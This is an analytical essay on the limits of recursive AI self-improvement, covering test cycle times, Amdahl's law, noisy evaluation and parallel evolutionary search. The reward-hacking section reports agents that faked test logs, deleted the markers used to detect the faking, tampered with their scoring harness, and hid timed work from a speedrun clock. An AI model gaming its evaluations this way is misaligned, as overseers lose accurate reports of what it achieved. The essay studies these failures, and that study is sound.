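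Karpathy expects all the frontier laboratories to adopt the method. His version had only 630 lines of code and theirs have vastly more, but he calls handling the larger codebases "just engineering". In his plan, a swarm of agents tunes small models and promotes the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. A cycle would therefore take five minutes only for the smallest models. Ideas that survive would go through longer runs, ending with the training of a frontier model.

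### The popular claim at measured speeds

The table applies these times to a loop that tries one change at a time. The last column uses the share of changes each system kept, where a comparable figure exists.

| Kind of cycle | Time per try | 100,000 tries | 100,000 kept changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, five-minute runs | 5 minutes | about 1 year | about 33 years |
| Training a GPT-2-level model | 1.8 hours | about 21 years | |
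| AIDE² | 1.9 hours | about 22 years | about 310 years |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 4.2 hours | about 48 years | |
| Outside grader, two submissions a day | 12 hours | about 137 years | |
| Frontier training run | 3 months | 25,000 years | |

To make 100,000 attempts in a week, autoresearch would have to run about 50 times faster and AIDE² more than 1,100 times faster. To produce 100,000 improvements in that time, autoresearch would have to run about 1,700 times faster and AIDE² about 16,000 times faster.

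These were modest experiments, and a large laboratory could shorten them. It could grade a candidate on all its tasks at once, so the test took only as long as the slowest task. It could also give each small training run more chips. Speedups of ten or a hundred times seem possible for cycles like these, so a year of five-minute experiments might shrink to a few weeks or less. For the frontier training in the bottom row, however, a hundredfold cut in time would still leave 250 years, and the laboratory would need to find that cut without making the models worse.

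### Amdahl's law

A cycle contains some work that a faster mind would speed up and some waiting that it wouldn't. In the 1960s the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how tightly the slow part limits the whole. If *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In a 100-minute cycle, an AI might spend 80 minutes thinking and writing and 20 minutes waiting. Thinking and writing 100 times faster would cut the 80 minutes to 0.8, but the waiting would still take 20. The cycle would then last 20.8 minutes, which is only 4.8 times faster. Even instant thinking and writing would make it only five times faster.

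Faster thinking would help much less in a loop like autoresearch. If Fable 5 spent 73 seconds on each proposal and the training run took five minutes, instant thinking would make the cycle about 1.24 times faster, and Sam Harris's millionfold speedup could not exceed that limit.

The same reasoning has been used to dispute *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast. The forecast estimated that people without AI help or additional computing power would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. It projected that AI would speed up the research by a factor of 5 at the level of a superhuman programmer, and later by 25, 250 and finally 2,000. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups this large require nearly every detail of the work to get faster. By the formula, a factor of 250 allows at most 0.4% of the original work to continue at its old pace, and a factor of 2,000 allows at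 most 0.05%, or about 43 seconds of a 24-hour day.

The forecast had anticipated this with the example of an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but carries them out no faster than people do. If carrying them out takes half of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of two. But the AI could still more than double the rate of progress, because it would learn more from each experiment. The law applies to a fixed list of tasks, and a better researcher can change the list. It might settle a question with a ten-minute test instead of a two-hour one, or predict the result well enough to skip the test. If the AI in the 100-minute example found methods that needed only five minutes of waiting, its cycle would take 5.8 minutes, a 17-fold speedup.

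*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts that good choices can make up for some slow steps but doubts they can make up for all of them. AI research also includes collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and progress in one activity doesn't simply multiply progress in another. The essay also argues that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late. *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* partly withdraws the criticism, admitting that the essay misunderstood what the AI 2027 forecast meant by a "superhuman AI researcher". It still finds the very high speedups hard to accept, but allows that this might be a failure of intuition.

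One comment on the original essay describes a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. It assumes that pure mathematics needs no computing for experiments. Progress should then be more than 1,000 times faster, because thinking is the only step that takes time. So the general argument that bottlenecks slow research doesn't rule out huge speedups. In AI research the bottleneck is computing power, and it is unclear how much experimenting a much better researcher could do without.

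Choosing better experiments may increase what an AI gains from each cycle without making the cycle shorter. This is a good argument that an AI could improve quickly, but it suggests that the AI would do so in fewer generations. It therefore gives less support than it first appears to the popular claim that an AI would go through hundreds of thousands of generations.

### Waiting for the next model

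An agent can use a better prompt immediately, but a better training method has no effect until someone trains a new model with it. The need to retrain could be a serious obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on existing chips. Davidson examined the problem for Forethought in what he presents as a rough note, using a short theoretical argument and a simple numerical model.

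The argument starts from the point where AI does all AI research. Software has doubled when the same computing power can achieve twice as much. Better software makes the AIs more productive researchers, but further improvements become harder to find. Davidson's central estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though he thinks it could take as few as two doublings or more than ten.

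Now suppose each round has two parts, finding better software and training a new model with it. For the pace to double, both must take half as long. The five doublings halve the research time, but the laboratory needs a sixth to halve the training time. When training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can train either a smarter model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, and it uses the sixth doubling entirely for speed.

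If research takes 12 months and training takes three, a round lasts 15 months. After five doublings of software, research takes six months but training still takes three, so the round lasts nine. The sixth doubling cuts training to six weeks and the round to seven and a half months, half the original. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% more software doublings. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly, because a doubling of pace that would have taken one software doubling then takes two. Davidson treats research and training as strictly sequential, though in practice researchers keep working while a model trains.

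In his numerical model, retraining has a much bigger effect. The model starts with an AGI that a laboratory has just spent 100 days training, and software improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. In one version, every better algorithm improves the AI immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. The new training adds to the original 100 days of training, so the AI improves slowly at first. After 60 days it has the equivalent of 1.6 times its original training, and after 100 days 2.5 times.

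The table gives the months until the equations send the AI's capabilities to infinity. Real capabilities would run into some other limit before that.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 100 days | With retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson's main comparison, 5 months against 16, is the middle row. It assumes that software has to double only three times, fewer than his central estimate of five. The top row is closer to that estimate, and in it retraining lengthens the time from 8 months to 27.

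If the first training run takes 30 days instead of three months, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it. The starting length also explains why the effect was so small in the theoretical argument, which assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as software progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when the explosion begins. In the numerical model, AI takes over research suddenly, while runs still take three months. The popular claim also involves a sudden takeoff, so the numerical model fits it better, though it is the less favourable of the two.

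Some improvements need no retraining. Davidson lists better prompts, better tool use, ways to run a model with less compute, and perhaps fine-tuning. If these gains were large enough, the intelligence explosion could follow the faster version of Davidson's model. But they come mostly from changes to the harness, where Ord expects gains to run out soon.

Neither version needs anywhere near 100,000 generations. In the version with retraining, training becomes about a billion times more efficient by day 500, which is only about 30 doublings.

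### How short a training run can get

Davidson's sixth doubling depends on the assumption that laboratories can spread training over enough chips. If they can't, he warns, retraining could slow the explosion much more.

Training a model to a fixed level of capability takes far less time than it used to. OpenAI needed 168 hours to train GPT-2 in 2019. In March 2026, Karpathy's program reached the same level in 1.80 hours, a 93-fold reduction, with newer chips, better methods and better data. Frontier laboratories have mostly used such gains to build more capable models, and their runs still lasted months. An AI that prioritized speed could use them to shorten its runs instead, but at some point it would face limits on how much time more chips can save.

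Training adjusts the weights in steps, each based on a batch of text. Each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so the steps have to happen in order. Each batch can be split across more chips, and on a small scale this speeds up training almost in proportion to the number of chips. For example, *nanochat* takes eight times longer to train on one chip than on eight. But to use thousands of chips efficiently, a laboratory needs larger batches so that each chip has enough work.

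Averaging over a larger batch of text makes each adjustment more reliable, so training needs fewer steps. When Karpathy doubled the batch for a 26-layer model to about a million tokens, the number of steps fell from 14,889 to 7,226. On the same eight chips, each step took nearly twice as long, so the run was only about 5% faster. With twice as many chips, it might have taken close to half the original time. He also found that the best batch size depends on the model, and that the smaller size suited his 12-layer model.

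The benefit runs out when the adjustment is already reliable and more text barely changes it. A common approximation is:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

The program would need a minimum number of steps even with unlimited text in each batch. It needs twice that minimum at the critical batch size, and 1.1 times the minimum at ten times that size. Ten times as many chips could process the larger batch in the same time per step, so a 90-day run at the critical batch size would take about 50 days. The laboratory would pay for 5.5 times as much computing to save 40 days, and no number of additional chips could bring the run below 45 days.

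Data movement limits how fast each step can run. At the end of a step, the chips have to combine their adjustments before any can start the next. If the model is too large for one chip, they also have to pass intermediate results to one another during the step. Dividing the arithmetic among more chips makes each chip's share smaller, but the data still has to travel between them, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for it. Amdahl's law applies here as well, with communication as the part that doesn't speed up.

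Suppose a 90-day training run has 100,000 steps, a round number chosen for illustration. Each step takes 78 seconds. To finish the run in a day, each step would have to take 0.86 seconds, and to finish in an hour, 0.036 seconds. In that time, the data would have to pass through every layer of a huge network and back, and the chips would have to exchange the results. Storing numbers less precisely makes them quicker to move and multiply. Karpathy's switch to a less precise format was the main change in a run that finished about 4% faster, although the model improved slightly less with each step.

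In reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the model has to finish an attempt before it gets a score. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 25 minutes at Fable 5's speed and a little over two minutes at Sol's fastest, plus the time for any programs the model runs along the way. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't remove this wait.

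## How good changes are told from bad ones

Testing a change can take far more money and time than making it. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports figures for both steps in a coding agent modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Writing a new version of the agent cost about $0.12 and took 11 minutes of processor time. Running that version on 50 programming exercises cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours.

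Even a test that takes a lot of time or compute gives only an estimate of how good a change is. The loop selects changes by their test scores, so if a score rises through luck or cheating, the loop adds a generation without improving the system.

### Choosing on a noisy score

Two equally good agents will rarely get the same score on 50 tasks. Giving both the same tasks helps, because the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. The remaining error comes from the tasks where their results differ. Its typical size is:

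noise = √(v ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *v* is roughly the share on which the two versions get different results. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured *v* at about 0.03 to 0.2 when models rewrote their own instructions. If *v* is 0.1, the noise on a 250-task test is two percentage points. Halving the noise takes four times as many tasks.

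Plant and animal breeders have a similar problem, and Hu and Tang borrow their formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

*S*, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and *R*, the response, is how far their offspring exceed it. *h²*, the heritability, is the share of the variation that parents pass on. Suppose a farmer breeds only from plants 10 cm taller than average. If half of the variation in height is hereditary and the rest comes from soil and light, the offspring will be about 5 cm taller than average.

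In a self-improvement loop, luck in the test plays the part of soil and light:

h² = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here *s* is the spread in the candidates' true quality, and *e* is the noise in their scores. If both are two points, *h²* is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or one half. On average, the highest scorer among four candidates will then appear 2.9 points better than a typical candidate but will really be only 1.5 points better, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. The table shows how this changes with the size of the test.

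| Tasks in the test | Noise (points) | h² | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 4 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.50 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Smaller tests exaggerate the winning change's advantage and lead to worse choices. But increasing the test from 250 tasks to 4,000 takes 16 times as much testing and raises the winner's real advantage by only about a third, so a self-improvement loop with good proposals can make progress with a fairly rough test.

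Rough tests do more harm when most proposals are bad. Suppose the average proposal makes the system two points worse. In the 250-task example, a candidate that scores two points above the current version is four points above the average candidate. Half of that four-point gap is probably luck, so the candidate's expected real gain over the current version is zero.

Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for jobs such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems, and most of the rewrites were bad. Each generation, a model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the highest scorer if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite often improved on the one-sentence instruction the model started with. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the setting.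 When the loop used 16 questions to score the rewrites, the winner's real advantage over the others was between 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage.

In a second study, whose design they registered in advance, Hu and Tang compared the loops' final scores with accuracy on new questions. The scores overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Larger tests led to better final instructions for classifying questions but not for the mathematics problems. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried beat keeping whatever scored higher.

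### False gains over many cycles

How false gains accumulate depends on whether the loop draws new test tasks each time. Suppose it does, every proposal makes the system 0.1 points worse, and the noise is two points. A proposal will score higher than the current version 48% of the time. After 200 cycles, the loop will have kept about 96 changes and the system will be almost ten points worse, although the measured gains will average 1.6 points each and total about 150. Similarly, slightly harmful mutations can spread through a population by chance. Hu and Tang saw performance decline in their exploratory runs, but not in the registered study.

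Most loops reuse the same tasks, which partly protects them. A version that got in by luck keeps its inflated score, and the next candidate has to beat it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what happens if no proposal makes any difference and each score is an independent draw. The expected number of accepted changes after *N* proposals is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

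Under these assumptions, luck alone would produce 4.2 accepted changes from 99 worthless proposals, 6.5 from 1,000, and only about 11 from 100,000. The main run of AIDE² kept seven of 99, not many more than luck would produce. The better evidence that AIDE² improved comes from the benchmarks its loop never used.

Reusing tasks creates another problem, because later proposals can adapt to the test's peculiarities. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such adaptation and luck let bad changes through. A small model spent 200 rounds improving a program that predicts the type of forest on a patch of land. It proposed up to eight changes per round, and the researchers checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples kept outside the improvement loop. Under common selection rules, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real gain or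 did harm.

Sun and colleagues' rule, REUSE, accepted no false changes. Under REUSE, the model sees only which change was accepted, not the scores, and accepting a change requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. REUSE kept 3.2 changes per run, while a rule that always took the best-scoring candidate kept 13.0. Both ended up about seven points better than the starting program. If each accepted change counts as a generation, the second rule produced about four times as many generations but made no more progress.

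REUSE guarantees, with a chosen probability, that every change it keeps is a real gain. Over a very long run, this takes an enormous test. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is approximately:

smallest gain = √(2 × d × L ÷ n)

Here *d* is the share of tasks on which two versions differ, and *L* grows with the number of ways the run could have gone so far. With *d* at 0.1 and a 5% chance of any error in the whole run, detecting a one-point gain takes about 10,000 tasks in the first round. If the loop tries one candidate per round and keeps a tenth of them, detecting the same gain takes about 65 million tasks by round 100,000. A loop can run without this limit on the chance of error, as the experiment shows, but then we can't be sure how many of its generations are real improvements.

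Even without the guarantee, small gains are hard to detect. If *v* is 0.1, the test needs 4,000 tasks for a one-point gain to be twice the size of the noise, and 400,000 for a gain of 0.1 points. Polyglot has 225. This is a problem for the popular claim, because in a process with hundreds of thousands of improvements, most would presumably be small.

Larger tests take more time or more machines. If AIDE² repeated each 1.9-hour test four times to halve the noise, it would need 7.6 hours on the same machines, or 1.9 hours on four times as many. The extra machines could otherwise test three more candidates.

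Researchers don't always make these checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems said to improve themselves recursively. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that weren't used in selection, and only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

### Reward hacking

Testing on more tasks makes a lucky score less likely, but it doesn't help if the system finds a way to raise its score without doing the work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping forms of this problem, which is called reward hacking or specification gaming. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and the system satisfies it without achieving the rule's purpose. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but a bug or oversight in the environment lets the system get around the task.

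According to Sakana AI, an agent in its Darwin Gödel Machine faked a test log and later took the log as evidence that its code had passed. The researchers then asked the system to stop the faking, and scored each version with a program that checked for it by looking for special markers in the agent's output. Some versions faked less, but others deleted the markers, despite explicit instructions not to, and one of these got a perfect score.

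Later versions in a self-improvement loop can inherit a trick of this kind. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to examine the published records of several systems for edits that made a version seem better without making it better, or that broke rules about records, access or completeness. It reported at least one such edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations. The system's final best agents contained an average of 3.5 such edits, including some from the first ten iterations.

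These figures include incomplete records as well as deliberate cheating. In a test with planted examples, Luna found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless edits.

The CIFAR-10 speedrun shows how real progress and gaming can occur together. Entrants compete to minimise the time it takes to train a neural network, on a single chip, to recognise small photographs with 94% accuracy. In 2026, researchers gave three frontier models the record-holding program, which took 1.98 seconds, and a budget of 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve it. Claude Fable 5 set a new record of 1.828 seconds, mainly by starting the training on shrunken images, a trick that was common in similar contests but new to this one.

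The real gain was 7.6%, but the scoring program had shown about 22% during the runs. Fable had moved some data preparation to before the clock started, resubmitted equivalent code to try to get a faster machine, and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the chip cool. The researchers had to remove the gaming from the best solution and run it 200 times to find the real gain.

Much of the gaming came late. In several runs, Fable reported that it had finished, an automatic message told it to keep improving its score, and it then turned to tricks like the cooling pause. It called its faster algorithms "genuine" but didn't use that word for the tricks. A loop that runs for 100,000 cycles would probably spend many of them with the easy improvements used up and an instruction to keep raising the score.

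Hacking doesn't have to increase as a system improves. Srikanth and colleagues saw it decline over successive versions of AIDE². One simple precaution is to restrict which files the agent can change, as Fu and colleagues did when their system tried some edits that would allow more time or more attempts in the test. This protects the scoring program's code, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

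### Cheaper tests

Fu and colleagues tried to speed up the self-improvement loop with SIFT, a system that appeared in September 2026. Instead of waiting for a new agent's benchmark results, SIFT uses a judge model that reads the complete code of two agents and predicts which will perform better. It compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest earlier ones.

SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every agent a strength θ:

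probability that A beats B = θ_A ÷ (θ_A + θ_B)

The system finds the agent strengths that best fit the results so far. It uses the judge's ranking and the available benchmark scores to choose which agents to develop further. Benchmark tests continue in the background, starting with the most promising agents, and the search doesn't wait for them to finish.

One comparison costs about $0.044, so ten cost less than a tenth as much as a test on 50 exercises. SIFT raised an agent's score on Polyglot from 14.2% to 35.1% in 30 steps and under five hours. Three more SIFT runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% after 80 steps, though with a different model writing the edits.

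On TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the judge also corrected for lucky scores. The agent with the highest score during the search, 19 out of 50, solved only 28.1% when Fu and colleagues tested it three times on all 89 tasks, below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge ranked highest had scored 18 out of 50 but solved 36.7% in the same retest. The judge had identified from the code alone that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default.

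The judge was a stronger model than the one doing the coding, but an AI at the frontier would have no stronger model to use as a judge. With a weaker judge, the ranking was still useful overall, but it correctly ordered only half of the pairs among its five highest-ranked agents, no better than chance.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, went further in November by removing task scores from the loop altogether. In each generation of their system, ELITE, a model looks for weaknesses in the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, compares the seven programs, decides which of their features would work together, and writes a single new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes automatic checks, which test only that it runs and can use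 its tools.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with two systems that do use scores. All three started from the same agent and model. The two score-based systems guided their searches with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. None of the searches used the other two benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
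|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched the others on SWE-bench Pro and beat them on the other two benchmarks, where the others scored about the same as the starting agent. Much of what the others gained by following scores seems to have been specific to the test.

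ELITE may have worked so well because the starting agent was easy to improve. In one run that Ren and colleagues later examined, six of the first seven proposals raised the score from 60% to between 77% and 83%, so the system hardly needed to tell good changes from bad. The seventh lowered it to 3%. The first combined agent scored 81.7%, and four more accepted updates added only five points. Two of the run's updates made the agent worse, which the loop did not detect. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. A loop without scores would do worse in conditions like those Hu and Tang found, where most later proposals do harm.

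Both systems are much faster than the Darwin Gödel Machine but still far slower than the pace in the popular claim. At just under ten minutes a step, SIFT would need almost two years for 100,000 steps. ELITE's generations took about half an hour each, so 100,000 of them would take more than five years.

### The evaluation problem

All these systems improved at programming, where a computer can run the result and check it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask what would guide an AI already better than people at most intellectual work, a question they call the "Evaluation Problem". The loop would need a score for general intelligence that keeps working above human level. The score would have to be fast and give useful feedback on most attempts, not only on rare successes.

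No score exists that reliably separates good changes from bad ones. People can't supply the right answers or judge the results quickly enough, and a fixed benchmark stops measuring progress once the AI solves nearly all of it. An AI strongly optimized to do well on a test also tends to find the test's flaws. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could stall or degenerate for lack of good feedback, though they leave open how serious the obstacle will be.

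Evaluation also has a theoretical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines whether any procedure that is sure to finish can evaluate a proposed self-modification. This question is related to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. In practice, though, a self-improvement loop only has to judge the candidates it produces.

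Several kinds of test work above human level, each in a limited domain. Machine-checked proofs cover mathematics and software that has an exact specification. A proof checker verifies each logical step, so it can confirm a proof that no person could have found. But it can't show whether a theorem is worth proving, and nobody has a specification for "a better scientist". The checker also has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers, but had no power to stop it.

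Self-play works for games and other contests with fixed rules and a clear winner. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It searched for better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network on the results. Since the opponent improves along with the player, the test never becomes too easy. But a win shows only that the new version is better at that game.

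If an AI judge replaces the rules of the game, the score can stop measuring improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

AI-built tests could cover more ground. In a setter-solver loop, one AI writes problems for another and makes them harder as the solver improves. This works best where the setter can check an answer reliably, as with a program that must produce a known output. Elsewhere, the AI that grades the answers may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote them. Chen and colleagues put this in a formula:

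false gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

Suppose the loop's judge is biased toward long reports, and the system learns to gain five undeserved points by writing them. If a second AI checks the results and fully shares that bias, λ is 1 and all five points look like real progress. If its errors are unrelated to the judge's, λ is 0 and the false gain disappears on average. But measuring λ requires a separate source of correct answers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that evolves its evaluators along with its agents and promotes a new evaluator only after comparing it with such a source. This comparison can catch an evaluator's errors only on questions where correct answers are available.

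Genewein and colleagues also suggest judging an AI by open-ended goals such as general scientific progress. These cover the widest range of abilities and have no top score for an AI to reach, as a benchmark does. But discoveries are rare and often take a long time to confirm, so the feedback would be sparse, noisy and slow.

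## What parallel search adds

A slow test limits how many changes an AI can try one after another, but the AI can still run many tests at once. With a two-hour test and 10,000 sandboxes, it could try 10,000 changes every two hours. The usual way to organise so much testing is evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, varies them, scores them and produces new candidates from the higher-scoring ones.

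### How the search works

Google's AutoML-Zero, from 2020, searched almost blindly, starting from empty programs and inserting, deleting or altering basic mathematical instructions at random. Most of these edits were useless, but the test tasks were so small that each processor core could score thousands of candidates a second. The search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard method of training them. Very fast generations were thus possible in 2020, as long as each candidate was a tiny program with a tiny test.

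DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, had a language model write the edits instead. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, is the best-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results.
2. The system draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
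3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, and a language model writes an edit. A fast model supplies most of the ideas and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and can become a parent itself.

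Many copies of this loop run at once, and each waits only for its own test. Novikov and colleagues designed the system to try as many ideas as possible rather than finish any single one quickly.

If every parent came from the top of one ranking, the population would soon consist of near-copies of the best program. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two methods for preventing this. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so that a short program competes only with other short ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive serves the same purpose.

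The candidates can also run searches themselves. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, it evolved programs that search for an answer, each with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a low-compute search through millions of possibilities.

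### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, set in 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

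AlphaEvolve has also slightly sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it runs on. It made a kernel used in that training 23% faster on average. This cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the run. Amdahl's law limits the overall gain here, as it does for thinking speed.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory) than people had produced in months of work. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These gains are large for a single component, but a component's speed can be doubled only a limited number of times.

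Others have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that uses islands and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) presents a related approach, in which teams of AI agents improve quantum algorithms and a proof checker verifies the results. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents use Gemini 4.

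### Why 100,000 sandboxes are not 100,000 generations

Abundant computing power buys width (candidates tried at once) much more easily than depth (cycles in sequence), but extra width soon brings very little.

Suppose the effects of proposed changes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that a change lies more than *z* standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). With *n* candidates, the best should lie near the point where that chance is one in *n*, which gives:

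expected best ≈ √(2 × ln n)

The approximation is somewhat high, but it shows that the result grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. The table gives more exact values. Its last column assumes that the average change makes the system two standard deviations worse, so about one change in 44 helps. Karpathy's autoresearch kept about one in 35. The loop keeps the best candidate only if it beats the current version.

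| Candidates per cycle | Best candidate, in standard deviations above the average one | Average gain per cycle, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0085 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

The first 100 sandboxes make each cycle about 60 times more productive, because a single candidate usually fails. But going from 100 sandboxes to 100,000 multiplies that gain by less than five.

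An AI could also divide 100,000 tests between sandboxes and cycles in different ways. If 100,000 sandboxes run once, the system improves by 2.4 standard deviations. If 100 sandboxes run for 1,000 cycles, it improves by about 520 standard deviations, and if one sandbox runs for 100,000 cycles, it improves by about 850. These totals are optimistic because they assume that scores are perfectly accurate and that every new version is as easy to improve as the last. Even so, the gap is wide because a single round can keep only one of its 100,000 candidates.

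On the same assumptions, a week of one-hour cycles would produce a gain of about 90 standard deviations with 100 sandboxes and about 400 with 100,000. The larger search needs a thousand times as much computing power but completes the same 168 generations.

Successful searches have been fairly shallow so far. The 48-multiplication result took 15 successive edits, from a system that typically works through thousands of candidates. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four search systems, with 100 steps per run. The winning program was typically four steps from the starting program on programming contests and six on mathematical problems. Most of the other steps went to dead-end branches. The seven improvements in AIDE² also came one after another. If Srikanth and colleagues had tested 99 rewrites of the original agent at once and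 kept the best, they would have had one generation instead of seven.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared width and depth by testing three evolutionary systems against a model that wrote a fresh program each time. An evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens as a fresh attempt because its prompt included the current program and some earlier ones. With the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and lost one of them very slightly.

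In the other three comparisons, evolution won by 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Good programs for this problem can be improved repeatedly, so a long series of revisions helps. The comparison may also understate the value of evolution, because its scores were still rising at the end, while those from fresh attempts had nearly levelled off. The last doubling of fresh attempts raised the best score by at most 3.6% in any task, and not at all in one. Improving an AI system is probably more like the Heilbronn problem than the others, since nobody expects to write the best possible research agent in one attempt.

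### When width helps

The bell curve is a pessimistic assumption if a few changes are far better than the rest. Suppose one change in 10,000 doubles a system's speed. One sandbox running five-minute tests would take 35 days on average to find it, while 10,000 sandboxes would have a 63% chance of finding it in the first five minutes. If a gain twice as large is four times as rare, trying 100 times as many candidates makes the largest gain found about ten times as large. AI research has some changes like this. In nanochat, the new training text sped up training by more than all 20 of the agent's improvements combined.

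Parallel search also helps with rugged problems, which have many solutions that no small change can improve, most of them mediocre. A single run gets stuck on one of these, while separate runs get stuck on different ones, and at least one may find a good solution. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit by running three search systems 40 times each on five tasks. For the system EvoX, taking the best of 40 runs instead of a single run raised the score by 19% on the Heilbronn problem, but by only 0.8% on packing circles into a square and less than 0.01% on a scheduling task.

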